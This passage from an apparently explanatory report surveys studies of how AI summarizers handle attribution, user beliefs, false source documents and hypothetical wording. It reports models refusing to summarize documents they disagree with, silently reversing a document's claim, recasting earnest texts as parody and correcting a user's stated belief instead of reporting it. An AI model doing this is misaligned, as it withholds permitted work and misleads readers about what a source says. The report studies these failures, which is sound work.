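The wording of the test probably made such errors more common. Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link to the broadcaster's content in 54 percent of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 percent. The EBU researchers suggest that Gemini may have responded to the request for particular sources by naming them without using them. Someone who asks about the news without naming a broadcaster might see fewer of these errors.

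There are other reasons not to read 6 percent as an error rate for summaries. The assistants were answering questions and had to find their own material. If an assistant relied on a web page that had already dropped "the White House said", the attribution was gone before the assistant began to write. The journalists also didn't rate any answers written by people, so we don't know how often a hurried person would make the same mistakes.

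The 6 percent figure is also not a good guide to late 2026. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, and the assistants had already shown a sign of improvement. Of the answers the BBC collected in December 2024, 12 percent had significant problems separating opinion from fact, compared with 3 percent in its share of the 2025 study. The questions and product versions had changed, and the samples were small (362 and 237 answers), but all four assistants improved on this measure.

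The EBU doesn't seem to have published another round of results since October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on those results.

### A newer test of news chatbots

The most relevant follow-up is by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, in six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent right, and GPT-5 got 85 percent.

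Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In more than 70 percent of them, the chatbot had found no useful source or had used one with different details. Only 67 errors came from attributing a fact to the wrong person, organization or place, and 23 came from losing or misapplying a qualifier, such as confusing "proposed" with "enacted". Together, these 90 errors make up less than 1 percent of all answers, including the correct ones.

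These results are encouraging because they suggest that chatbots rarely mix people up once they have the right article. But they don't measure how often chatbots would include the attribution in their own summaries, because a multiple-choice question can supply it for them. One question asked for the number of detainees that an official named Saad Maan had given. A chatbot that picks the right number gets full credit, even if it would have left out Maan's name when writing its own account of the story.

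### Documents that the user supplies

Hagar and colleagues, who introduced the term attribution drift in their newsroom test, came closer to the summarizing task because they supplied the documents themselves. The TikTok collection had 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five queries, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to detailed questions about particular court cases. They gave each tool 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time, except for ChatGPT, which couldn't take 300.

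Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one error. The rate was 40 percent for ChatGPT, 40 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches a citation to each passage it writes. Hagar and colleagues think the citations partly explain the difference. It is plausible that a tool that has to cite a passage is less likely to present an opinion as a general truth. But with only 10 or 15 answers per tool, this gap could be due to chance, and the tools also differed in how they searched the documents.

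The descriptions of the errors are more useful than the error rates. Some summaries presented concerns quoted in a news article as the tool's own assertions. Others kept a trace of the attribution, in phrases such as "is seen as", but didn't say who held the view. A lenient grader might accept "TikTok is seen as a security threat" because it doesn't quite present the claim as fact, but the reader can no longer tell whether the view belongs to a senator, a court or the public. The tools also made up descriptions of the documents, for example that an article was "written for a general audience".

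Hagar and colleagues treat the results as a guide to the kinds of error to expect, because the sample was limited. The tools ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or similar models from the summer of 2025.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives a worked example of a summary that loses an important attribution. Several documents describe a drug recall. In one, the manufacturer says an impurity came from an outside supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trace the contamination to the manufacturer's own plant in Ohio. A language model's summary of all the documents mentioned "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and left out the Ohio plant.

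"Linked to" has the same effect here as "is seen as". It sounds cautious but hides the manufacturer's interest in blaming someone else. Omitting the regulator's finding wouldn't by itself be a stance error, but without it, readers can't tell from the summary that the manufacturer's claim was disputed. If the summary had kept "the manufacturer said", a careful reader might at least have wondered what the regulator thought. This is a single example chosen to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

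Another 2026 experiment suggests that strong models usually name a quotation's author correctly when the prompt gives the name. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to summarize in one sentence the context in which a quotation was written. In one version, the prompt listed five quotations with their authors, including the quotation in question. Claude 4.6 Sonnet then failed to name the right author 1 to 3 percent of the time, depending on which of four racial groups the author belonged to. The failure rate for GPT-5.1 ranged from 4 percent for White authors to 12 percent for Asian authors, and for Llama 4 Maverick from 18 to 32 percent across the groups.

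The instructions didn't ask for the author, and Berman and colleagues don't claim that a model should always name one. A sentence about a quotation's background can be accurate without a name. The differences between groups are harder to justify, because the quoted authors were similarly famous. If summaries show the same pattern, they will leave some people's claims unattributed more often than others'. However, the experiment used isolated quotations, and a news story contains many more reminders of who is speaking.

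### What happens when space runs out

Summaries drop attributions partly because they have to be shorter than the original. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested this with two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on the shortened notes that AI agents store about past conversations and rely on later. Kwon had found in an earlier study that 55 percent of notes drawn from hearsay in conversations no longer showed that the claim was hearsay, compared with 7 percent of notes from business email.

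For the new experiment, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms. Applied to the dam, they would look roughly like this:

> The dam has a crack (per a resident; unconfirmed).

> CLAIM: The dam has a crack
> SOURCE: a resident
> CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

The model had to compress eight notes, one of them the test claim, into 25 words, or 12 in a stricter version. A second run of a model, without access to the original, then classified the claim as presented as established fact, presented with qualification, or left out.

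Haiku kept the qualification 30 percent of the time with labels and 14 percent with the version in brackets. Sonnet kept it 56 and 41 percent of the time. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and got almost exactly the same difference.

Haiku's 25-word summaries stated 28 percent of the bracketed claims as bare fact, qualified 21 percent, and omitted the rest. So more than half of the claims they kept had lost their frame. With labels, only about a fifth of the claims they kept were stated as bare fact.

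Making a note longer with irrelevant words didn't help. Full sentences, such as "This came from a resident", did about as well as labels, though the experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good. When preparing a text for a model to summarize, it seems best to state the source outright rather than in an aside. That is hard to do in news, where most attributions are a "she said" at the end of a sentence.

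These length limits are much tighter than an ordinary summary's. With more room, the effect was small, and in an early round the strongest model kept every qualification in both forms. Kwon wrote all the claims, and the grading model came from the same family as the models under test, although its grades matched Kwon's own on 86 percent of the 50 results Kwon checked. The grader checked only whether a claim was still qualified. It would presumably have passed a note that changed "per a resident" to "per an engineer", so the experiment measures how often qualifications are lost, but not how often claims are attributed to the wrong person.

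It also doesn't distinguish losing a claim's source from losing its uncertainty. A model can name the person who made a claim and still change how certain that person sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured changes in certainty in scientific and medical texts that models had rephrased. It found them in up to 75 percent of the outputs, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim sound more certain as less certain.

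Labels helped least where the sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team says that the Helsinki office is responsible for a client, while the account plan lists Berlin. The format has one slot for a source, so both had to go into it. On Sonnet, labels lost their advantage over brackets for claims of this kind, though there were only seven. The drug recall also has conflicting sources, a manufacturer and a regulator who give different origins for one impurity. Kwon suggests a format with room for more than one attribution but has not tested it.

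## What happens when the model disagrees with the text?

In the drug recall, two sources within the text contradicted each other. A text can also contradict what a model learned in training, and the model may then correct a claim it should report. Here, a model "disagrees" with a claim if it would answer "false" when asked directly about it.

In the simplest case, a user tells a chatbot, "I believe that humans use only 10 percent of their brains," and then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. The right answer is 10 percent, although the belief is a myth. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou says that ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is wrong instead of acknowledging that the user believes it.

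### "Do I believe that X?"

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Belief in the Machine*. They argued that earlier research concentrated on complex abilities, such as working out what other people think, and neglected the more basic difference between fact, belief and knowledge. Their benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. One task takes 500 true and 500 false statements and puts each into the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the correct answer is always yes.

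A journal version covering 24 models followed in November 2025. According to a press release about it, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. This was little improvement on the 38.6 percent for older models, although the newer models were much better at recognizing false statements (91.5 percent correct, up from 71.5).

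The results were different when the belief was someone else's. For statements such as "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6 percent lower when X was false, compared with 15.5 percent for the older ones. This is good news for summaries, because most of the beliefs they report belong to third parties. It also suggests that the newer models can represent a false belief but tend to correct it when it is the user's own. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to correct users' false beliefs but not other people's.

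### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the first-person task with 10 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Besides "believe", the researchers tried 17 other expressions, including "think", "was told", "am 80% confident" and "seriously doubt". For each one they calculated

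gap = accuracy on true claims − accuracy on false claims

and averaged it over the models. The gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did better when the claim was false.

We would expect that reversal if the models were judging X rather than the user's attitude to it. Someone who seriously doubts a false claim is right to doubt it, so a model that checks the claim and then endorses or rejects the user's position will say yes when the claim is false and no when it is true.

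Some of the other errors are more debatable. People usually say they "remember" something only if it happened, so answering no to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" is arguably correct when X is false. That reasoning doesn't apply to "am certain", because people are often certain of things that are false.

The user's stated confidence also mattered, but only at 100 percent. From "0% confident" to "80% confident", the five largest models were at least 73 percent accurate on both true and false claims. At "100% confident", their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones. Perhaps "I am 100% confident that X" reads more like a statement about the world than about the speaker.

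The models also differed a lot. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97 percent of the false beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 93 percent, and Qwen 3.5 35B, from a newer family, acknowledged only 33 percent. (The "27B" in a model's name means it has 27 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

### Why this looks like confusion about the task

These errors may occur because models cannot separate a belief from the truth of its content, or because they are answering the wrong question. One response from Gemma 3 12B shows the second problem. The user "supposed" something about the First Crusade that contained factual mistakes. The model began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true," listed the mistakes and answered no.

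To see how common this was, Nguyen and Salim had another language model sort 9,000 samples of written reasoning by their approach. About 43 percent included fact-checking. When the claim was false, 25 percent of the samples with fact-checking ended in the right answer, compared with 76 percent of the rest. This doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, because some questions might both invite fact-checking and be hard for other reasons.

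The researchers therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the 10 models' average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
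| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One added sentence raised Qwen 3.5 35B's accuracy from 33 to 96 percent. A model that couldn't separate belief from truth shouldn't improve that much. All three instructions also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief, and the reminder may have helped by itself. But the instruction that permitted fact-checking contained the same reminder and raised accuracy only to 56.8 percent for verbs of positive belief, so most of the gain for those verbs seems to come from the ban on fact-checking.

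A more serious problem is that the right answer is always yes, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would produce the same improvement. Nguyen and Salim showed that the models weren't just choosing the first option on the list, but their test had no questions to which the right answer was no. They suggest adding some in future, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?"

Evidence from a different task makes inability less likely, at least for larger models. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which one character has a false belief about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The model has to say what the second character thinks the first one believes. Both colours appear in the text, in random order, so the model can't succeed by copying the latest one. Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained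 to follow instructions, passed at about 7 billion parameters and above, and the frontier models made no errors. Base models, which have had only pre-training, failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, though they may have the ability and not show it in this format.

### What attention to the claim has to do with it

Nguyen and Salim also looked inside the models. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation. It gives every earlier token j a score s and turns the scores into weights:

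weight of token j = exp(s_j) / sum of exp(s_k) over all earlier tokens k

The researchers measured how much of this weight fell on the claim X just before each model began its answer. For false claims, the share was higher when the model then answered wrongly. In Qwen 3.5 35B, for example, it was 7.1 percent before wrong answers and 3.8 percent before right ones. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten models, even after the researchers controlled for the claim's length.

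They then tried to reduce this attention by adding a negative number to the score of each token in the claim while the model wrote its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B they used −2, which cuts exp(s) for those tokens to about 14 percent of its previous size. The model then acknowledged 71 percent of false beliefs, up from 59 percent. It had not just become more likely to say "yes", because when they asked it whether the false claims were true, where the right answer is "no", its accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 percent.

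This shows that attention to the claim contributes to the errors in one model. It doesn't establish a general mechanism, because in eight of the other nine models the change was about one point or less, and the smallest model got worse. The method also weakened only the direct route from the claim to the answer, so other parts of the prompt could still carry information about the claim. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the ban on fact-checking worked much better, raising the share of acknowledged false beliefs from 51 to 92 percent.

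### When a whole document is wrong

Most tests of summaries leave out documents that contain falsehoods. The grading scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for instance, assumes that the source doesn't contradict what is known about the world. Zahraei and colleagues built the FaithConflict dataset to study the cases this assumption excludes.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. Only the claim differs. One document might say that infants should sleep on their backs, which is the standard safety advice, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers call the document a model should agree with "confirming" and the other "opposing".

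The claims fall into three groups:

- Safety topics, such as health misinformation and stereotypes about groups of people (386 pairs).
- Facts and mathematics with no obvious safety risk, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth (248 pairs).
- Contested questions in politics, history, morality and science, on which a model should have no firm view (306 pairs).

Each model received a document and an instruction to summarize it in one sentence. An LLM judge then put the answer into one of eight categories. The table illustrates the categories with invented summaries of the document about infants sleeping on their stomachs.

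| Category | Possible summary | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their stomachs. | Faithful |
| Separate note | A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] | Faithful |
| Hedging | A large study claims that infants should sleep on their stomachs. | Unfaithful |
| Editorial label | A large study falsely claimed that infants should sleep on their stomachs. | Unfaithful |
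| Added correction | A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their stomachs. However, they are safer on their backs. | Unfaithful |
| Recasting | This text is a parody of a medical study. | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | Unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their backs. | Unfaithful |

Recasting a text frames it falsely, and so does hedging that makes a sincere report sound doubtful. Silent inversion changes the content and credits the study with a claim that came from the model. A refusal misreports nothing, but it leaves the reader without a summary.

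The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = share of faithful summaries of confirming documents − share of faithful summaries of opposing documents

A model that is generally bad at summarizing should do badly on both versions, so the gap between its scores should be near zero. A large positive gap means that the model's faithfulness depends on whether it agrees with the source.

### What the models did with false documents

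Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. All of them had a positive gap, meaning they were faithful to the confirming document more often than to the opposing one. The smallest gap was 3.8 points, for a version of Tulu 3 8B that had received no safety training. This model was faithful only to the confirming document in 70 pairs and only to the opposing one in 35, a modest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

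In tests from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99 percent of the confirming documents faithfully but only 66.7 percent of the opposing ones. That gap of 32.3 points was the largest. The gap was 20.5 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for DeepSeek-V3.

The average gap was about zero on contested questions, 16.8 points on facts and mathematics, and 30.7 points on safety topics. Models therefore seem to depart from a document when they firmly disagree with it, and more readily when the claim could do harm.

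The gap doesn't measure how badly a model misleads its readers. More than half of Claude's unfaithful responses to opposing documents were refusals, which readers wouldn't mistake for summaries. On safety topics, Claude refused to summarize 46.6 percent of opposing documents and silently inverted the claim in 1.3 percent. Tulu 3 70B, after preference training, had a slightly smaller overall gap but silently inverted the claim in 46.9 percent of opposing documents on safety topics.

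GPT-4o did this too. One document asserted that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. GPT-4o's summary said that an international study had found no evidence of such harm. Someone who reads only the summary will have a more accurate view of same-sex parenting, but will wrongly think the document supports that view and might even pass the document on as reliable.

### Size and preference training

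In all five open-weight families, the larger finished model had the larger gap. In Llama 3.1, the gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. In Gemma 3, it rose only from 10.7 points at 12 billion to 13.5 at 27 billion. Larger models may be more confident that a false claim is false, and post-training may also do more to stop them from repeating it.

A comparison of training stages shows that model size alone can't explain the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first teaches a model to imitate good answers. DPO then trains it on preference pairs. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The table gives the faithfulness gap, in percentage points, after each stage.

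| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

After SFT, the larger Tulu model had the smaller gap, but DPO then increased that gap more than sevenfold. On opposing safety documents, DPO raised Tulu 3 70B's rate of silent inversion from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, but its rate of hedging only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. So a reader would have no way to notice most of the new errors.

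Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference pairs cause this. If the pairs favor a summary that avoids a dangerous falsehood over one that repeats it, the model learns to put avoiding the falsehood ahead of reporting the source. They tested this by training their own models on the Tulu data, with and without the safety examples. Without those examples, the gap after DPO shrank from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics but grew from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. The safety examples therefore contribute to the gap on safety topics, but about four fifths of it remained without them.

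Directly changing the preference pairs had a larger effect. The researchers reran DPO on Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary of a false document was preferred, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether the retrained model had become less safe in other ways.

They also found a possible sign of the conflict inside Gemma 3 27B. The model's internal activity differed fairly consistently between the two versions of a document. One end of this difference was associated with words such as "according" and the other with words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". Removing the difference raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 out of 30. But the researchers had specially selected the 30 documents, and a second scoring method gave a weaker result. Like the attention experiment, this shows that an internal change can affect the error in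 one model, but it doesn't show how other models produce the error.

### How reasoning turned reports into parodies

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether models do better if they first write down what the document claims, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the summary. GPT-4o hardly changed, and the finished Tulu 3 70B improved slightly. But Llama 3.1 70B's share of faithful summaries of opposing documents fell from 69.6 to 54.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 66.7 to 10.3 percent.

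Claude recast 36.7 percent of the opposing documents as fiction, satire, parody or something similar, and its reasoning suggests why. In about 65 percent of the opposing cases, it argued that the document was misinformation, a fabrication, a test or otherwise untrustworthy. A language model writes its summary as a continuation of its reasoning, so once it has concluded that a document is fake, the summary is likely to say so.

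Claude did nearly the same to documents whose claims it should have accepted. It recast 30.9 percent of them, and its share of faithful summaries of them fell from 99.0 to 42.4 percent. Because both shares fell by a similar amount, the gap between them stayed at about 32 points, which hid how much worse the summaries had become. Disagreement with the claims can't be the whole reason. Claude also seems to have distrusted the template, and in one case it remarked that the document gave no specific data.

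In other cases, a person who checked only the reasoning would miss the failure. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure, never mention whether the claim was true, and then weaken or reverse the claim in the summary.

Written reasoning can also help. The researchers tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9 percent without reasoning to 30.5 percent with it, and every model improved. The posts don't imitate scientific reports, so there may have been less in them for the models to expose.

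### Is it wrong to be suspicious?

The FaithConflict documents are strange. If a text written in the style of a research institute claims that a major study has proved the Earth is flat, it is probably a hoax, propaganda or a test. Claude called one such document fabricated, which was correct because the researchers had made it up. A human assistant given the same text would probably comment on it too.

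But being suspicious of a text doesn't settle how to summarize it. A moderator who wants to know what a hoax claims needs an accurate account of it, and a doctor may need to know a patient's mistaken belief to make a diagnosis. "Parody" is also a poor description of a document that presents its claim in earnest, even if it is a fake. And reversing the claim without saying so can't be defended as caution, because it gives the reader no hint that anything is wrong with the source.

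The artificial style of the documents limits what we can infer about ordinary use. In the Reddit posts, silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that their main results don't estimate how often the problem occurs in deployed systems. They also tried to include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in part of the study but got no usable results for either, so the effect of disagreement on the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

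### When "claims" is the better word

The scoring also penalizes wording that an editor might well prefer. The judge had to mark a summary as unfaithful if it changed "confirmed" to "claims", or even if it added "according to the document". As we saw with news answers, summaries often present somebody's opinion as fact, and "claims" prevents that error.

We can estimate how much this matters by counting hedged summaries as faithful. GPT-4o hedged its summaries of 6.0 percent of the opposing documents and 0.4 percent of the confirming ones, so its gap would shrink from 20.5 to about 15 points. For Tulu 3 70B after DPO, the gap would shrink from 31.2 to about 28 points. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on how we score the word "claims".

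A version of the test without summaries supports this. The researchers gave each model the document and its claim and asked whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The model had to pick one answer, so careful wording couldn't help. The average gap on safety topics was still 33 points for the open-weight checkpoints. Claude's gap was largest, at 45.4 points, when they asked it to extract the document's conclusion exactly as stated.

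The objection is much stronger for the Reddit posts. Between 37 and 46 percent of the summaries written without reasoning counted as unfaithful, but most of these only hedged. If we count hedged summaries as faithful, the range falls to between 5 and 19 percent. A hedged summary such as "The post claims that the vaccine changes your DNA" is a good summary of an anonymous post. The posts also had no counterparts that made true claims, so we can't tell whether the models hedged because they disagreed or because they treat all Reddit posts this way.

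With the paired documents, we can answer part of the objection. GPT-4o almost always kept "confirmed" or an equivalent when the claim was true, and hedged more often when it was false. If it had written "claims" for every study, we could have called that a cautious habit. Because the verb instead varied with whether the claim was true, it conveys something about the model's opinion while appearing to describe the source. A neutral phrase such as "the document says" would avoid this if the model used it for every document.

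### A separate note

A summary can report a false claim accurately and still warn the reader, if it keeps the warning separate from the report. One summary in the study reported that, according to a document, a major study had proved that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. It then added in brackets that this contradicts the scientific evidence. The judge counted the summary as faithful, although it used the verb "claims", which would have counted against it without the note.

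Most models almost never added such notes unprompted, though Gemma 3 27B did so for 24.4 percent of the opposing documents on safety topics. Claude more often put its correction in the summary itself, at least for facts and mathematics. This gives the reader much the same information but separates the source's view from the model's less clearly.

Zahraei and colleagues also tried telling the models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge or opinion. This instruction, which is close to the ban on fact-checking in Nguyen and Salim's experiment, helped many models. GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries of opposing documents rose from 78.6 to 96.1 percent, DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2 to 97.0 and Claude's from 66.7 to 75.5. For these models, part of the problem seems to be confusion about the task. But even with the instruction, GPT-4o's summaries sometimes reversed a claim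 without indicating the change.

The instruction made summaries less faithful in 4 of the 15 models. Without it, Gemma 3 12B often repeated a stereotype accurately and then added a note rejecting it. The instruction forbade such notes, and the model's share of faithful summaries on documents about social groups fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent.

It might work better to tell the model to state the source's claim first and put any disagreement in a labelled note, but the researchers didn't test this. A note takes up space, and the model's objection can be wrong, as Claude's treatment of the true documents shows. But the reader would still have the claim as the source made it, and could check both the claim and the objection.

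## Does a summary keep what might happen apart from what did?

The false documents in those experiments stated their claims outright. But much of what people write is about events the writer doesn't claim happened. Engineers plan for floods, doctors consider diagnoses, and reporters describe accidents that a quick response prevented. If a summary drops the words that mark such an event as planned, possible or imagined, readers will think it happened.

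Modal words such as "may", "must" and "would" are the best-known markers, and one word can have several meanings. *Modality and Language* illustrates this with "have to", which can express a conclusion drawn from wet umbrellas ("It has to be raining"), a hospital rule ("Visitors have to leave by six p.m.") or a means to an end ("To get home in time, you have to take a taxi"). A summary stating that the visitors left by six would report a rule as something that happened.

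*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that a summary can confuse. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, as when a patient may have pneumonia and an X-ray could settle the matter. Hypothetical uncertainty arises when the writer is only considering a case. Someone who writes "Call me if the patient gets pneumonia" gives no opinion on whether the patient has it or will get it.

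*Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015) describes a way to label sentences about events that may not have happened, for use in machine translation. The scheme marks a trigger (the word that expresses the modality), a target (the event it applies to) and a holder. In "The council wants to replace the gate", the trigger is "wants", the target is the replacement and the holder is the council. The scheme treats a sentence without a trigger as something the writer firmly believes. This default worked reasonably well on the documents the researchers used, but they note that it could fail in fiction, where many sentences describe an imagined world without a trigger to mark it as imagined. Long hypotheticals have the same problem.

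### How far an "if" reaches

Take an invented passage from the emergency plan for the dam:

> If the spillway jams in a storm, the lake tops the wall within hours. Water reaches the school by midnight. The hospital moves its patients upstairs. By morning, the town has lost its only bridge. The council ordered a second gate in May.

Only the "if" three sentences earlier marks the sentence about the bridge as hypothetical, so the reader has to remember that it still applies. The reader also has to notice where the hypothetical ends, because the council really did order a gate. The only clues are the change to the past tense and the date.

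| Possible summary | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A jammed spillway could cost the town its only bridge. The council has ordered a second gate. | Faithful |
| The town has lost its only bridge. | Frame loss |
| If the spillway jams, the council will order a second gate. | False framing |
| A storm could cost the town its only bridge. | Keeps the possibility but omits the jam, so the danger seems greater |

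In an easier case, which linguists call modal subordination, the later sentence has its own modal word. *Modal Subordination* (Roberts, 2015) discusses the example "A wolf might come in. It would eat you first!" Here "it" need not refer to an actual wolf, because "would" continues the supposition. The second sentence means that if a wolf came in, it would eat you first. If the second sentence were "It is hungry", the speaker would have to have a particular wolf in mind.

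*Intensional Anaphora* (2026) gives a formal account of this. A modal statement has a restriction, which sets out the situations under consideration, and a scope, which describes what happens in them. An if-clause usually supplies the restriction. In "If Sal has a pet, it must be a donkey", the restriction is that Sal has a pet and the scope is that the pet is a donkey. When a later modal has no if-clause, the theory gives it an unspoken restriction that refers back to the earlier modal statement. For the wolf, this gives:

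restriction of "would": a wolf comes in

scope of "would": that wolf eats you first

A summarizer that keeps only the second sentence has to state the restriction explicitly. The word "would" shows that something is missing, but the emergency plan has no such signal, and its most dramatic sentence is also the hypothetical one furthest from the "if".

### What a counterfactual implies

Now suppose a news report on a real storm contains this sentence:

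> If the crew had not closed the gate at noon, the water would have reached the school.

Most readers will conclude that the crew closed the gate and that the water didn't reach the school, although the sentence states neither. The summary "The water reached the school after the crew failed to close the gate" uses much the same words and gets both facts wrong. A good summary could keep the conditional, or say that the crew kept the water from the school by closing the gate at noon.

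Rewording the conditional as a fact relies on an inference that can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a 1951 example in which someone says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The speaker may well be offering the symptoms as evidence that Jones did take arsenic, in which case a summary saying that he didn't would contradict the speaker.

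According to Zakkou (2019), philosophers and linguists have long agreed that people who use conditionals like "if X had happened" often convey that the if-clause is false, but don't have to. A summarizer should therefore keep the conditional unless the rest of the text gives evidence that X didn't happen.

### Do models notice "might have"?

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether models can tell what a text says happened. They used invented people and things so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They changed each of 50 plain statements in five ways and kept the question the same. The table shows shortened versions of one item, whose question is "What did the Zogloxians fight for?"

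| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights |
| Negated | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| Doubted | It is unlikely that they fought for women's rights. | None |
| Modal verb | They might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| If-clause | If they had fought for women's rights, society might have changed. | None |
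| Would-clause | In a progressive society, they would have fought for women's rights. | None |

The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral. All did almost perfectly on the plain statements, and all but Mixtral handled "not" well. Their scores fell sharply on conditionals and especially on modal verbs. In 95 percent of the cases where ChatGPT should have answered "None" but didn't, it answered as if the statement were plain, which would be frame loss in a summary.

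The format may exaggerate the problem, though. A model could answer only with words from the text or with "None", so it couldn't write "possibly women's rights", as it could in a summary. Most models improved when the researchers added a second step that asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer. Some models had apparently understood the "might" but had given the nearest available answer.

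Basmov and colleagues also ran the test with real facts. Models were more likely to treat a hypothetical as fact if it agreed with what they already knew. When it conflicted with that knowledge, they tended to answer "None", the right answer for the wrong reason. Sometimes they ignored the text altogether. When told that the Deutsche Mark "may be" the currency of Germany now, a model answered "Euro". This suggests that a summary is more likely to present a hypothetical as fact if it is plausible than if it is absurd.

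These models are now several generations old, and there doesn't seem to be a newer version of this exact test.

### Working out what would have happened

Most recent tests with "counterfactual" in their titles measure a different skill. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, give the example of a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The question is what the student would have scored with tutoring. The answer comes from two functions:

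study time = f(tutoring, family income)

score = g(tutoring, study time, family income)

In the example, tutoring would raise study time to nine hours and the score to 85. A model that can't calculate the 85 may still be an excellent summarizer, because summarizing only requires recognizing that the student never scored 85. A model could also calculate the 85 correctly and then report it as fact, writing "The student scored 85 after tutoring."

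Yang and colleagues split the task of answering "what if" questions into four stages, from finding the relevant variables to predicting the outcome. In the first stage, GPT-5 scored 92 out of 100 at finding the cause in a set of everyday questions, but 69 on questions about running computer code. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) also tests causal reasoning, by converting models' answers to "what if" questions into graphs of causes and effects.

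*Better Think Thrice* (2026) separates the two skills more clearly. It says that a model must first understand that the question is about a changed world and then infer what follows there. A faithful summary needs only the first step, so we can learn little about summaries from a low score on a test that combines them.

### Six labels for a medical note

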